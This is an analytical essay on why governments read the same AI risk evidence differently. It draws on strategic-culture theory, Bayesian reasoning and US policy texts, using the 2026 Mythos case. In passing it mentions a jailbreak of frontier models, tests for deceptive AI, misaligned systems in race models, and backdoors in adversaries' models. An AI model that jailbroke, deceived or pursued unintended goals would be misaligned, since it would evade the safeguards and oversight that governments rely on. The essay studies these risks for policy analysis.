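# How national strategic cultures shape the way states read AI risk evidence

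## What shared AI risk evidence is, and what strategic culture means

Governments setting AI policy increasingly work from the same evidence. International scientific panels publish assessments, government institutes publish test results for new models, and public databases record incidents and hazards. Officials still draw different conclusions from it. One proposed explanation is strategic culture, a term from security studies for a political community's lasting shared beliefs about threats and the proper ways to achieve security. The idea comes from Cold War research on Soviet nuclear doctrine, and scholars have disagreed ever since about what it covers and whether it can be tested.

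In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation. ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. US officials treated the model as a matter of national security. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help the country or, in the wrong hands, harm it. The Indian government was most concerned with who would get to use the model.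 No Indian company was among the selected organisations, and the government opened talks with Washington and Anthropic to secure "equitable" access, according to Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos*, which drew on a report in The Economic Times.

The contrast sharpened in June over two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The US government said it had learned of a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to switch off both models for all users worldwide. Some weeks later, India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, met American officials. He then reported an assurance that Washington would not cut off access once it had granted it, according to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*.

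Still, the two governments' responses overlapped a good deal. The White House was itself negotiating to deploy Mythos Preview in federal agencies, and India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the threat "unprecedented". These news reports also don't show that officials in either government acted on AISI's figures specifically.

### Findings, estimates, priorities and contributions

Arguments about episodes like this one tend to confuse four things: capability findings, risk estimates, policy priorities and contributions. A capability finding, such as AISI's 73 per cent, is a record of what a model did in a test. A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely and how severe the resulting harm will be. It depends on facts that testing the model cannot provide, such as who will get access to it and how fast defenders repair their systems. According to Axios, as cited by ThePrint, Anthropic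 made such an estimate when it privately warned senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year. A policy priority is what a government most wants to secure in response, such as control over a model or access to it. A contribution is the money, testing, information, access, binding rules or restraint that a state gives to reduce a risk that others share.

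Governments can disagree at each step, often for mundane reasons. India runs identity, payments and health records on linked public digital systems, and its main payments network alone handles over 18 billion transactions a month. Kazim Rizvi, founder of the Indian think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that an AI system of this class would not need one catastrophic flaw in Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, because it could exploit mediocre flaws spread across Aadhaar and a connected system for sharing financial data. A country without linked systems like these could accept the same finding and reasonably expect a smaller or different loss, even if its strategic culture were the same as India's.

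The link between a state's estimate of a risk and its priorities is just as weak. Indian officials asked for access to the model because they thought the danger was serious, and they wanted Indian companies to have it so that critical infrastructure would not be left vulnerable. It would be wrong to read the request as a sign that Delhi thought the risk was small.

Contributions are even harder to interpret because states can free-ride, benefiting from risk reduction that others pay for while contributing little themselves. Suppose five states can each spend 3 units on work that brings 1 unit of benefit to each of the five. If all five do the work, each gains 5 and spends 3, for a net gain of 2. But a state that sits out while the other four act gains 4 and spends nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to the rest, and if all do, nobody gains anything. Published test results work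 the same way. Britain paid for AISI's evaluation, and Indian readers learned the outcome for free. Access to a model is different because its owner can exclude people. The incentive to free-ride is also weaker when one state expects to benefit so much that it would pay for the work alone. An observer cannot infer a state's beliefs from its contribution, because a government may contribute little for several reasons. It may think the risk is small, it may lack the laboratories and access that testing requires, or it may think the risk is large and expect others to deal with it, which is what people mean when they criticize free-riding.

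### What governments now have in common

Shared evidence here means findings that several governments have received in the same form. The broadest are two scientific assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Published evaluations by government institutes such as AISI are a second source. Incident reports are a third, and their quality varies a lot. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. One entry, *Indian Government Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), covers Sitharaman's meeting with bank leaders about Mythos. According to its AI-written summary, no actual incident had occurred. The entry documents a government's alarm, so a second government that read it as evidence of harm would be counting the first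 one's risk estimate as a finding.

Sharing matters because it rules out the simplest explanation of disagreement, that one state has seen evidence the other has not. If Washington and Delhi disagree about the same document, the difference must come from what each believed beforehand, how exposed each is to the risk, what each stands to gain, or how each government's officials habitually think about danger.

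In practice, sharing evidence never removes every difference in what states know. American officials had Anthropic's private warning in the spring, and in June they had whatever lay behind the jailbreak report. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary who met Krishnan, declined to discuss the talks publicly because, he told reporters, they were "very sensitive national security discussions". Indian organisations got their first access to Mythos Preview only in early June, according to Hindustan Times, so for about two months India was judging the model from descriptions while American companies were running it. Two states can have the same public evaluation but different private evidence, and an outsider who sees only the public part may mistake a difference in information for a difference in culture.

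### Strategic culture: Snyder, Gray and Johnston

The concept of strategic culture grew out of a similar problem. In the 1970s American planners were working out doctrines of limited nuclear war, in which each side would hold back from certain targets and weapons to keep a war from escalating. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Snyder (1977) argued that these doctrines conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, which had their own historical, institutional and political origins. Soviet leaders might therefore not observe the restraint that the Americans were counting on. He defined strategic culture as the ideas, emotional responses and habitual behaviour that members of a national strategic community learn from one another. He cautioned that evidence about Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs could change slowly as technology and other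 conditions changed, and that the temptations and constraints of an actual crisis might also influence what leaders did.

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist of the same first generation, generalised this idea. In *Strategic culture as context*, Gray (1999) defines culture as the persisting ideas, attitudes, traditions, habits of mind and preferred methods of a community with its own historical experience, and he includes behaviour in it. Culture is the context in which people make decisions, and it also shapes those decisions from within, because the people and institutions that decide grew up inside it. His example is Britain in the First World War, when a maritime power raised a huge army and fought on the continent, against its own strategic tradition. He grants that culture does not explain that choice, but argues that it explains why the role felt so alien to the British and why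 so many of them concluded afterwards that they must never repeat it. Gray therefore thinks the concept is useful for interpreting observed behaviour, but mostly cannot predict it.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard specialist on China, objected to defining strategic culture as both beliefs and actions, because no action could then count against the concept. To make it falsifiable, he confined it to ideas. *Caveat Emptor* (Johnston, 2023) defines a strategic culture as a set of taken-for-granted concepts about the role and effectiveness of military force, which produces a ranking of options that seems uniquely realistic to those who hold it. An analyst can identify a community's strategic culture by asking how frequent it thinks conflict is in human affairs, how far it sees disputes as zero-sum (one side's gain being the other's loss), and how well it thinks violence works. A community that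 answers "high" to all three is hyper-militarist, and one that answers "low" to all three is hyper-pacifist. The analyst then tests separately, against other factors, whether these beliefs drive conduct. Johnston's study of Ming-dynasty China shows why he insists on this separation. He found that officials professed a Confucian ideal but made decisions according to a harder doctrine of preparing for war.

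Gray replied that separating culture from behaviour is like a doctor treating body and mind as separate. He conceded that his early writing had been "perilously tautological" in places, and even that it might be desirable to reserve "culture" for ideas and call the behaviour "style". In *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston answered that the two agreed on a great deal, including that strategic cultures are critical to explaining how groups think about and act on the use of force.

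Poore (2003), in *What is the context?*, criticized both sides of the exchange between Gray and Johnston. He pointed out that Gray treats culture as present everywhere but lets geography and other outside factors overrule it, which implies that something stands outside culture. Poore proposed going further in Gray's direction. He argued that material facts have meaning for strategists only through culture, and that scholars should describe particular cases closely and give up on causal tests. He accepted that this makes the theory circular. He also pointed out that Johnston never quite says how to measure a culture or establish why it arises when it does.

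Whether the definition of strategic culture should include behaviour remains unsettled. A review by the American research company NSI (2023) put "patterned behaviors" back into the definition. Gray came to see the question as urgent for theory builders but otherwise of no great significance, as he wrote in a 2006 essay reissued by NIPP (2026), a US defence policy institute.

### What would count as proof

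He was wrong about that when the question is how states read AI evidence. Suppose someone claims that India sought access to Mythos because its strategic culture values independence from great powers. If culture includes behaviour, the request is part of the culture and fits the claim, but a decision to reject the American model would have fitted equally well.

Johnston's rules require the analyst to establish the belief from material other than the act it is meant to explain. He suggests looking at stock metaphors, favourite historical analogies (Munich for some, the "century of humiliation" for China) and statements of cause and effect that recur in a country's texts or are conspicuously missing from them. The analyst then derives a ranking of options from the belief and tests that prediction against a rival explanation. In this case, material position is a strong rival. Almost any government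 with exposed payment systems, no comparable model of its own and no place on Anthropic's list would have asked for access, and almost any government with legal power over the developer would have been tempted to use it. Culture and material position predict the same conduct, so the episode gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

Better evidence of culture's influence would come from two states in similar positions that respond differently, each in line with beliefs documented beforehand. Another check is how quickly those beliefs change. Gray argues that culture changes slowly, and he doubts that anything that can be reshaped within a decade deserves the name. A government may act against its culture under pressure, so one reversed decision proves little. But if the beliefs that officials express about AI risk flip after an election, they more likely came from the government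 of the day than from strategic culture.

Johnston's standard is the right one for causal claims such as "culture set this state's risk estimate". Gray's approach is still useful for working out what officials mean by a word such as "security" or "sovereignty". The public record is rarely enough to separate culture cleanly from circumstance, so the weaker term *national outlook* is helpful. It means the set of priorities (security, development, rights, sovereignty) through which a state's officials interpret AI evidence, whether those priorities come from culture, from interests or from whoever is in office.

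Johnston also warns that analysts who have learned not to assume that others think as they do can make the opposite error, which he calls "maximum difference imaging". He cites the American stereotype of the Chinese as masters of long-term strategy and deception, and the Chinese stereotype of Americans as hegemonists. Within China he finds at least three strands of strategic culture: a hyper-militarist one, an ordinary realpolitik one concerned with sovereignty and national interest, and a liberal one that sees development as generally good for all sides. He advises analysts to say which type of culture China's present decision-makers hold, and to avoid speaking of "Chinese strategic culture" at all.

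### Strategic culture and military AI

The most direct application of strategic culture to AI is *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, a handbook chapter by Theo Farrell and Kenneth Payne. They expect culture to shape the development and use of military AI at the organisational, national and international levels, and they see early signs of difference between the United States, Russia and China. In an essay for a British military readership, Payne (2021) points out that rival armies of the 1930s all had tanks but used them in very different ways. He expects British military AI to differ from China's for similar reasons, including the British army's attachment to mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, lists cultural and doctrinal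 factors among those that will determine how far AI disrupts the military balance.

This only partly applies to how states read AI risk evidence. The tank example concerns how armies use a technology, and armies that use a weapon differently may agree entirely about how dangerous it is. Farrell and Payne also wrote at the start of the 2020s, when they could still describe AI as a narrow, modular intelligence. The concept of strategic culture also fits this subject imperfectly. Gray defines strategic behaviour as whatever bears on the threat or use of force for political purposes. A finance minister telling banks to secure their computers fits that definition poorly, and European law on fundamental rights fits it even less well.

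Shared understandings of military AI may not remain purely national. In their chapter, Farrell and Payne suggest that common views of what is appropriate and effective may develop across groups of states and scientific communities, and eventually internationally. If the same happens with views of AI risk, a shared scientific report could gradually reduce the differences between governments as well as reveal them. A comparison made in any one year would then show those differences while they were still changing.

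### Five unlike actors

The United States, China, the European Union, India and the Gulf states differ in more than strategic culture. For example, the US government could order Anthropic to act, while the Indian government could only make a request. With only five cases, it is hard to separate the effects of such differences from those of any difference in culture.

The EU is not a state. Its institutions write AI law for the whole Union, but defence and intelligence remain largely with the member governments, so an EU text reflects a bargain among countries with different strategic traditions. Listing the EU alongside its members can also count the same countries twice. For example, the Hindustan Times list of nine new signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, included the EU and three of its members, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece. The Gulf,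 by contrast, has no common authority that sets AI policy. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have separate governments and investment funds, and they compete with one another, so a claim about any one of them needs evidence specific to that country.

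## Theory: how a national outlook can change what a finding means

Two governments that receive the same finding about AI can differ in five ways. They may start with different priors, the probabilities they gave a claim before seeing the finding. They may disagree about how diagnostic the finding is, meaning how strongly it bears on the claim. They may classify the problem differently, for example as a cyber threat, a danger to financial stability, a violation of rights or dependence on foreigners, and the classification decides which ministry acts. They may weigh the losses differently. And one government may have to give up more than the other to act. Priors and diagnosticity change the risk estimate, while the last two differences change only a government's willingness to contribute. Classification can change either.

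### Different priors

Suppose the claim is that hackers using AI will cause a major failure of a country's critical infrastructure within two years. The finding is a published evaluation in which a new model completes expert-level hacking tasks. Bayes' rule gives the estimate that a government should hold afterwards, and it is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10 per cent becomes 1 to 9:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

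The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose both governments accept a ratio of 5. A government with a prior of 1 per cent starts at odds of 1 to 99, moves to 5 to 99, and ends with an estimate of 4.8 per cent. A government with a prior of 10 per cent starts at 1 to 9, moves to 5 to 9, and ends at 35.7 per cent. The gap between them grows from 9 percentage points to about 31, even though both took the evidence into account and agreed on its strength.

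Priors can differ for good reasons. A country where hackers have shut down hospitals has reason to start with a higher prior than a country with no such history. Strategic culture could also supply a prior. Officials who see conflict as normal would start with a higher probability that a rival will use AI against them.

More evidence should in principle gradually remove these differences. Four independent findings, each with a ratio of 5, would take the first government from 1 per cent to 86 per cent and the second from 10 per cent to nearly 99 per cent. But independent findings are hard to get. If three institutes run similar tests on the same model, their results are closer to one finding than to three.

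### Different views of how much a finding proves

Governments may also disagree about the ratio, often because they trust the source to different degrees. A trustworthy evaluator might report an alarming result half the time if the claim were true and one time in ten if it were false, which gives the ratio of 5. An untrustworthy evaluator, perhaps a company looking for publicity or a state laboratory whose government wants an excuse for export controls, might report an alarming result half the time whether or not the claim were true. A government that thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the evaluator is trustworthy should use a ratio of 1.25. The same report would then raise the probability it gives the claim from 10 per cent to only 12.2 per cent.

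Distrust can change the direction in which evidence moves people's views, as well as how quickly it moves them. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, by Henderson and Gebharter in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, studies Bayesian models in which people hold views about a hypothesis and about the reliability of their sources. In these models, a difference in prior trust is enough for the same evidence to make one person more confident in the hypothesis and another less, even if both began with the same view of it. A difference in prior views of the hypothesis is not enough on its own.

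*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that people with opposing priors can both become more certain after seeing the same data without breaking any rule of good reasoning. Henderson and Gebharter retell a medical example from the paper. A test often comes back positive when a patient has both a disease and high blood sugar, or neither. One doctor thinks the patient probably has both and puts the chance of disease at 80 per cent, while another thinks the patient probably has neither and puts it at 20 per cent. Given the probabilities in the example, a positive result should raise the first doctor's estimate to 88 per cent and lower the second's to below 9 per cent.

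Something similar could happen when an AI company announces that it is withholding a dangerous model. Officials who think companies usually hide such problems may conclude that there are more to come, while those who think companies report them faithfully may be reassured that the safeguards work.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that people can go on disagreeing substantially, however much evidence they share, if they are even slightly unsure how that evidence relates to the truth. Expecting shared evidence to settle a disagreement therefore rests on the strong assumption that everyone knows this relationship. In one of the paper's examples, inspectors search a country for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if the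 inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments or the local geology.

Tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models have the same weakness. If every model from every laboratory fails the test, one government may conclude that the danger is general and another that the test is bad. Governments will not necessarily disagree permanently, because the result from Acemoglu and colleagues depends on the form their uncertainty takes. The same researchers also found that beliefs can be very close for long periods before they diverge, so a few years of convergence would not prove that governments had settled on the same interpretation.

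### Different classifications

An intelligence agency will see a model that finds flaws in banking software as a cyber threat, while a central bank will see it as a threat to financial stability. A data protection authority will ask whose records could leak. An industry ministry in a country that buys its models abroad will notice that a foreign company decides who may use this one. All of these descriptions are accurate, and each brings in different officials with their own budgets, legal powers and habits.

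In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) described an experiment in which DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave executives from sales, accounting, production and other divisions the same hypothetical data and asked what would be best for the company as a whole. The answers strongly reflected each executive's own department. Jervis saw the same tendency in the CIA. He was not surprised that it interpreted information in ways that stressed the need for its own techniques, because the agency would have lost its unique place in government if the "back alleys" of world politics had stopped mattering. If security agencies lead on AI in one country and the finance ministry leads in another, an apparent difference between the nations may be a difference between departments.

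The way officials classify a finding changes their estimate when it changes the claim they are assessing. One government may assess whether a hostile state will use a model against it, while another assesses whether it will lose access to the model. These events have different probabilities, so the two governments can announce different levels of alarm without disagreeing about any fact. Classification also changes willingness to contribute when it changes the remedy. A national security classification tends to make test results harder to share. If officials classify the same finding as a banking problem, they may want foreign regulators to have the results, because banks are connected across borders.

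Governments don't invent these categories from scratch. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines sociotechnical imaginaries, or shared visions of the future that a technology should bring about, by comparing three manifesto-like texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute portrays AI as a threat to human survival and wants international controls. The investor Marc Andreessen portrays it as a source of abundance and regards regulation as the danger. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from harms to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse the technology. This comparison can't show that any government adopted one of these visions. But all three texts come from American authors or organisations, which is a reason to be cautious about describing a single "American view" of AI risk.

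Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a comparison by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. Although their visions differed culturally, politically and economically, all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

### Weights, costs and the decision to contribute

Once a government has an estimate, it must decide whether to pay for reducing the risk. A simple rule is to contribute if

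p × r × L > c

Here p is the estimated probability of the harm, r is the share of the risk that the state's own contribution would remove, L is the loss as that state values it, and c is the cost of contributing, in the same units as L. If r is 0.1 and L is 1,000, the contribution is worth 0.048 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 4.8, to a government whose estimate is 4.8 per cent. That government contributes if the cost is 4 and refuses if the cost is 10, even though its estimate is the same in both cases.

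The value a government places on the loss, L, can change the decision in the same way. If that government valued the loss at 2,500, its contribution would be worth 12, and it would pay even the higher cost. A government that counts only harm within its own borders will use a smaller L than one that also counts harm elsewhere.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a model in which the outcome depends on weights of this kind. Two states each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The model fixes the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent and varies how bad a state considers a loss of control compared with the benefit of winning safely. It also varies the winner's advantage, the gap between the two states and the uncertainty about the technology.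 A race is the only stable outcome if both states fear a rival's lead more than a catastrophe, but both pause if they give catastrophe enough weight.

Roussel and colleagues say that states may race even while accepting that the race will probably end in ruin, but their own figure of 15 per cent does not support so strong a statement. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Still, the model supports the central point that states can agree about the probability of ruin and choose opposite policies, whatever the exact figures.

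*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of an AI race, also separates belief from exposure. Players can disagree about the risk that an advanced system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. They can also differ in how much they would lose if it were misaligned, but the paper leaves that complication for later research.

The cost c includes much more than money. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists several risks that a state may see in working with a rival. Joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities as a side effect, help the rival catch up, involve other strategic technologies, or give the rival a chance to do harm. For the United States and China, testing a frontier model together would carry all of these risks. A country with no frontier developer has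 fewer secrets to lose. It also gives up little by endorsing a pause in frontier development, because it has nothing to pause, so its endorsement contributes little.

The share r matters most for small states. If a country's efforts could remove only a thousandth of the risk, its contribution is worth less than 0.4 units even at an estimate of 35.7 per cent. The share also shrinks for any state when others have done the useful work, which is how the rule represents free-riding.

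### Why refusal does not reveal a low estimate

Rearranged, the rule is that a state contributes if p is greater than c divided by r × L. If r is 0.1 and L is 1,000, a refusal at a cost of 10 shows only that the state's estimate is no higher than 10 per cent. Outsiders rarely know c, r and L, so they usually can't establish even that. With the same r and L, a government with an estimate of 35.7 per cent will refuse if the cost is 40, and its neighbour with an estimate of 4.8 per cent will refuse if the cost is 10. The public record would contain two refusals, even though one government thinks the disaster more than seven times as likely as the other does.

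Contributions are no easier to interpret. A government that hosts an AI safety summit gets prestige, and one that funds a testing institute may get early access to new models. If those benefits cover the cost, a state that thinks the risk is tiny may still contribute.

Even serious scholars can easily mistake lighter regulation for a lower estimate of risk. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), a study of international AI relations, the Peking University scholar Qi Haotian (祁昊天, 2025) argues that perceptions of risk depend partly on culture, values, institutions and power. He says that China and the EU see data security as a high risk and the United States sees it as a lower one. But his main evidence for the American perception is that American regulation is lighter. American officials could accept the European estimate and still find strict rules too expensive, given how many American companies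 depend on collecting data.

Qi's example of autonomous weapons has the same problem. He attributes Russia's resistance to limits on them partly to a different perception of risk, but he also says Russia stresses the military advantage they would bring. Accepting limits would mean giving up that advantage, which a state could care about at any level of p.

Qi does identify a gap in the contribution rule. He argues that when states perceive a risk differently, the one that sees less danger tends to seek cooperation, while the one that sees more takes precautions. A high estimate may therefore lead a government to protect itself instead of cooperating. The rule accounts for this only if the analyst says what the contribution is. A ban on foreign models and a joint testing programme are both responses to danger, but only the testing programme clearly helps anyone else.

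The rule is useful for showing how many different combinations of belief and motive could lead to the same act. It is a simplification, since no government decides by multiplying three numbers. It also treats other states' behaviour as fixed and leaves out any special aversion to uncertainty.

### Jervis and the leak between motives and beliefs

Weights and costs don't change the estimate in the arithmetic, but they may change it in officials' minds. Jervis noticed that people's views on separate questions often fit together more neatly than logic requires. In the winter of 1939, Finns debated whether to let the Soviet Union have a military base. Those who thought that agreeing would have grave consequences also believed that the Soviets would back down if Finland stood firm, while those who thought conceding would do little harm believed that the Soviets would fight. Yet how much Finland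 would lose by conceding has little bearing on whether the Soviets were bluffing. Jervis advised decision-makers to be suspicious when unconnected beliefs all support the same policy, because such a position spares them a painful choice.

An AI official who would find regulation expensive and thinks the evidence of danger is weak is in this comfortable position. The cost of regulation may have influenced the official's estimate of the danger. Experiments on motivated reasoning address this possibility directly. Jervis thought that wishful thinking was less common than people supposed. He wrote that expectations seem to matter more than desires when the two clash.

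His central hypothesis is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories and images they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in the theory. He did not consider this irrational in itself, because a scientist who revised a theory after every odd result would make no progress, and the evidence available to governments nearly always permits several interpretations. His example is Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler but fitted each German action into his existing beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did.

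Jervis was writing about the intentions of other states, which those states often try to conceal, so applying his hypothesis to AI evaluations extends it. If the hypothesis holds there, governments should disagree less about capability findings than about risk estimates, because a model's score on a set of hacking tasks is fairly unambiguous, while the harm that will follow is highly ambiguous.

Some of Jervis's evidence supports a national explanation. He argued that officials draw their concepts partly from their own political system, and cited the historian Louis Hartz's view that Americans, who never had a social revolution, find it hard to understand countries that did. But Churchill and Chamberlain reached different judgements even though they came from the same country and, as Jervis pointed out, had presumably read the same history books at school. His theory of how preconceptions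 shape judgement therefore does not by itself explain how nations differ.

### Can interests explain it all?

A sceptic can accept the argument so far and still explain states' behaviour without culture. States differ in what they stand to gain and lose from AI, so rational governments should behave differently even if they interpret the evidence identically.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that interests alone can lead to either racing or restraint. In its model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Both know the danger and care only about profit. They race when the danger is low enough, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer stable and restraint is. The leader then stops at a chosen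 distance beyond the safety threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Faster safety progress and greater patience also favour restraint. Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms, but they think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

Both racing and restraint are stable at levels of danger between those two cases. Players with the same interests and information could end up doing either, depending on what each expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a similar situation, which it calls a trust dilemma, for states that want above all to survive. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, but the paper argues that states would do better to cooperate than to race to superintelligence. Jervis and the scholars of strategic culture study expectations about rivals, so their work can help explain which outcome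 occurs even in a purely rational model.

Explanations based on interests can also be empty. Suppose an analyst sees a state refuse to slow down, concludes that it must value supremacy highly, and then explains the refusal by that value. This is the same circular argument that Johnston found in definitions of culture that include behaviour. As with culture, the remedy is to measure the stakes before looking at the response. Where the measured stakes predict what a state did, culture adds nothing, and analysts should prefer the simpler explanation based on interests.

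### Observations that would separate the explanations

Jervis recommended that decision-makers decide in advance what evidence would count for and against their theories. The same practice applies to comparing governments. Seven kinds of observation would help. The first four would separate the effects of culture, interests and the government of the day, and the other three would identify the point at which states begin to differ.

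1. Compare states with similar stakes, such as the number of frontier developers they host, the exposure of their payment and power systems, and their dependence on foreign models. If they respond alike despite different traditions, interests are enough. Different responses count for culture only if they fit beliefs already on record.
2. Look at what happens when the government changes and the stakes do not. A quick reversal points to the government of the day, but a position that survives under opposing parties could come from culture or from interests. The test is of little use in China and the Gulf monarchies, where no opposition party takes over.
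3. Look at what happens when the stakes change under the same government, for instance because a country gains a frontier developer or loses access to a foreign model. Interests predict a prompt change of position. Culture predicts that officials will be slow to move, or will fit the new situation into old terms.
4. Compare ministries and parties within each country. If they disagree as widely as the countries do, national culture is a poor explanation.
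5. Vary the source. If officials accept from their own institute a finding that they dismissed when a foreign one published it, they disagree about how diagnostic it is. Their distrust could be a cultural habit or a reasonable response to past deception.
6. Vary the price. If a state that had refused joins in once someone else covers the cost, its estimate was probably high enough all along. If it still refuses when contributing is nearly free, it may think that the risk is small or that the measure won't work.
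7. Compare what officials say about probability with what they say about priorities, preferably in documents they wrote for their own use, since public statements may be bargaining positions. Different probabilities for the same claim point to priors or diagnosticity. The same probability followed by different policies points to weights or costs.

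## Policy documents: the United States and China

Analysts have to document an outlook before they can test it, and official texts are the obvious place to start. American and Chinese texts from 2025 and 2026 record which harms officials named, whom they blamed and what they proposed to do. Omissions can also be informative, but they are weaker evidence because officials leave things out for many reasons.

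### Vance in Paris and Kratsios in Delhi

Vice President J.D. Vance presented the new Trump administration's approach to AI at an international summit in Paris in February 2025. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His four main points were that American technology would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that AI should create jobs for American workers.

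Nearly all the dangers Vance described came from people. Regulators could paralyse a promising technology. Large companies could ask for safety rules in order to shut out competitors. Developers could build political agendas into their products, and he mentioned an image generator that depicted George Washington as black. Authoritarian governments could steal AI and use it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda. To counter this last danger, he promised that the US would guard its chips and models against theft and stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities that "threaten all of our people". So he accepted that AI could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, but none of his four main points concerned a model that malfunctions or escapes its developer's control.

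Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science office, was blunter at a later summit in Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. He objected to the fearful atmosphere of UN discussions and argued that policies built around "speculative risks" protect dominant companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy, and that centralised control in the name of safety would make tyranny more likely. He proposed that countries instead adopt American AI, with financing from US agencies and technical volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps. He presented this as a route to AI sovereignty, which he defined as owning and using the best available technology, and called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. Kratsios did accept some regulation, on the grounds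 that the public has to trust AI before it will use it. He favoured rules for particular sectors and uses, and a national framework that would protect children, workers and intellectual property and prevent censorship.

Johnston advised analysts to look at a community's favourite historical analogies. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel. *America's AI Action Plan* compared it to the space race. Kratsios chose nuclear power, which he described as a foundation for abundance that the world had abandoned for decades. In all of these comparisons, the mistake would be to hold back or fall behind. Someone worried about accidents could have used nuclear power to make the opposite point, so Kratsios's choice is some evidence of what he feared. But all three comparisons came from one administration, so they can't show that Americans in general think this way.

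### The American plan and memorandum

The planning documents show more concern about the technology itself. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, begins with a race for "global dominance" and soon turns to removing regulations. But it also aims to keep malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced AI and to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". It has sections on biosecurity, testing frontier models, and research into understanding and controlling AI systems. Charlie Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) points to a passage acknowledging that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks", including cyberattacks.

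The plan told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. An instruction to delete these harms is much better evidence of an outlook than silence about them would be. The plan also told the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points. Grace Dille, of the news site MeriTalk, reported that CAISI was also to work with national security agencies to look for backdoors and other weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy.

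In the official summary of its foreign policy section, the White House's *AI Action Plan* promises to prevent adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". This refers to rivals using American technology, not to free-riding on other countries' safety work. The plan also objects to international codes of conduct that it considers burdensome or that Chinese companies have influenced. It does not propose withdrawing, however, and Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* quotes its recommendation that the US use its position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote its own approach. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* criticizes the plan for treating partner countries largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into compliance.

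By early June 2026 the State Department had described a narrower objection. *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (Nextgov, 2026) reports Under Secretary Jacob Helberg as saying that the White House was highly sceptical of supranational bodies that try to govern. But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how to proceed. The phrase "real-world harms" is hard to apply to test results. A test in which a model breaks into simulated networks has harmed nobody, so an official could treat the result as an early warning of a real harm or as one of Kratsios's speculative risks.

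The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, covers the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It addresses a danger that the speeches hardly mention, that the government might depend on a single company. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces rely. To do this, they must buy from several suppliers, write protective clauses into contracts, and terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They must also help AI companies resist malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's outputs. The memorandum also treats the American government itself as a possible source of harm, since it forbids the agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

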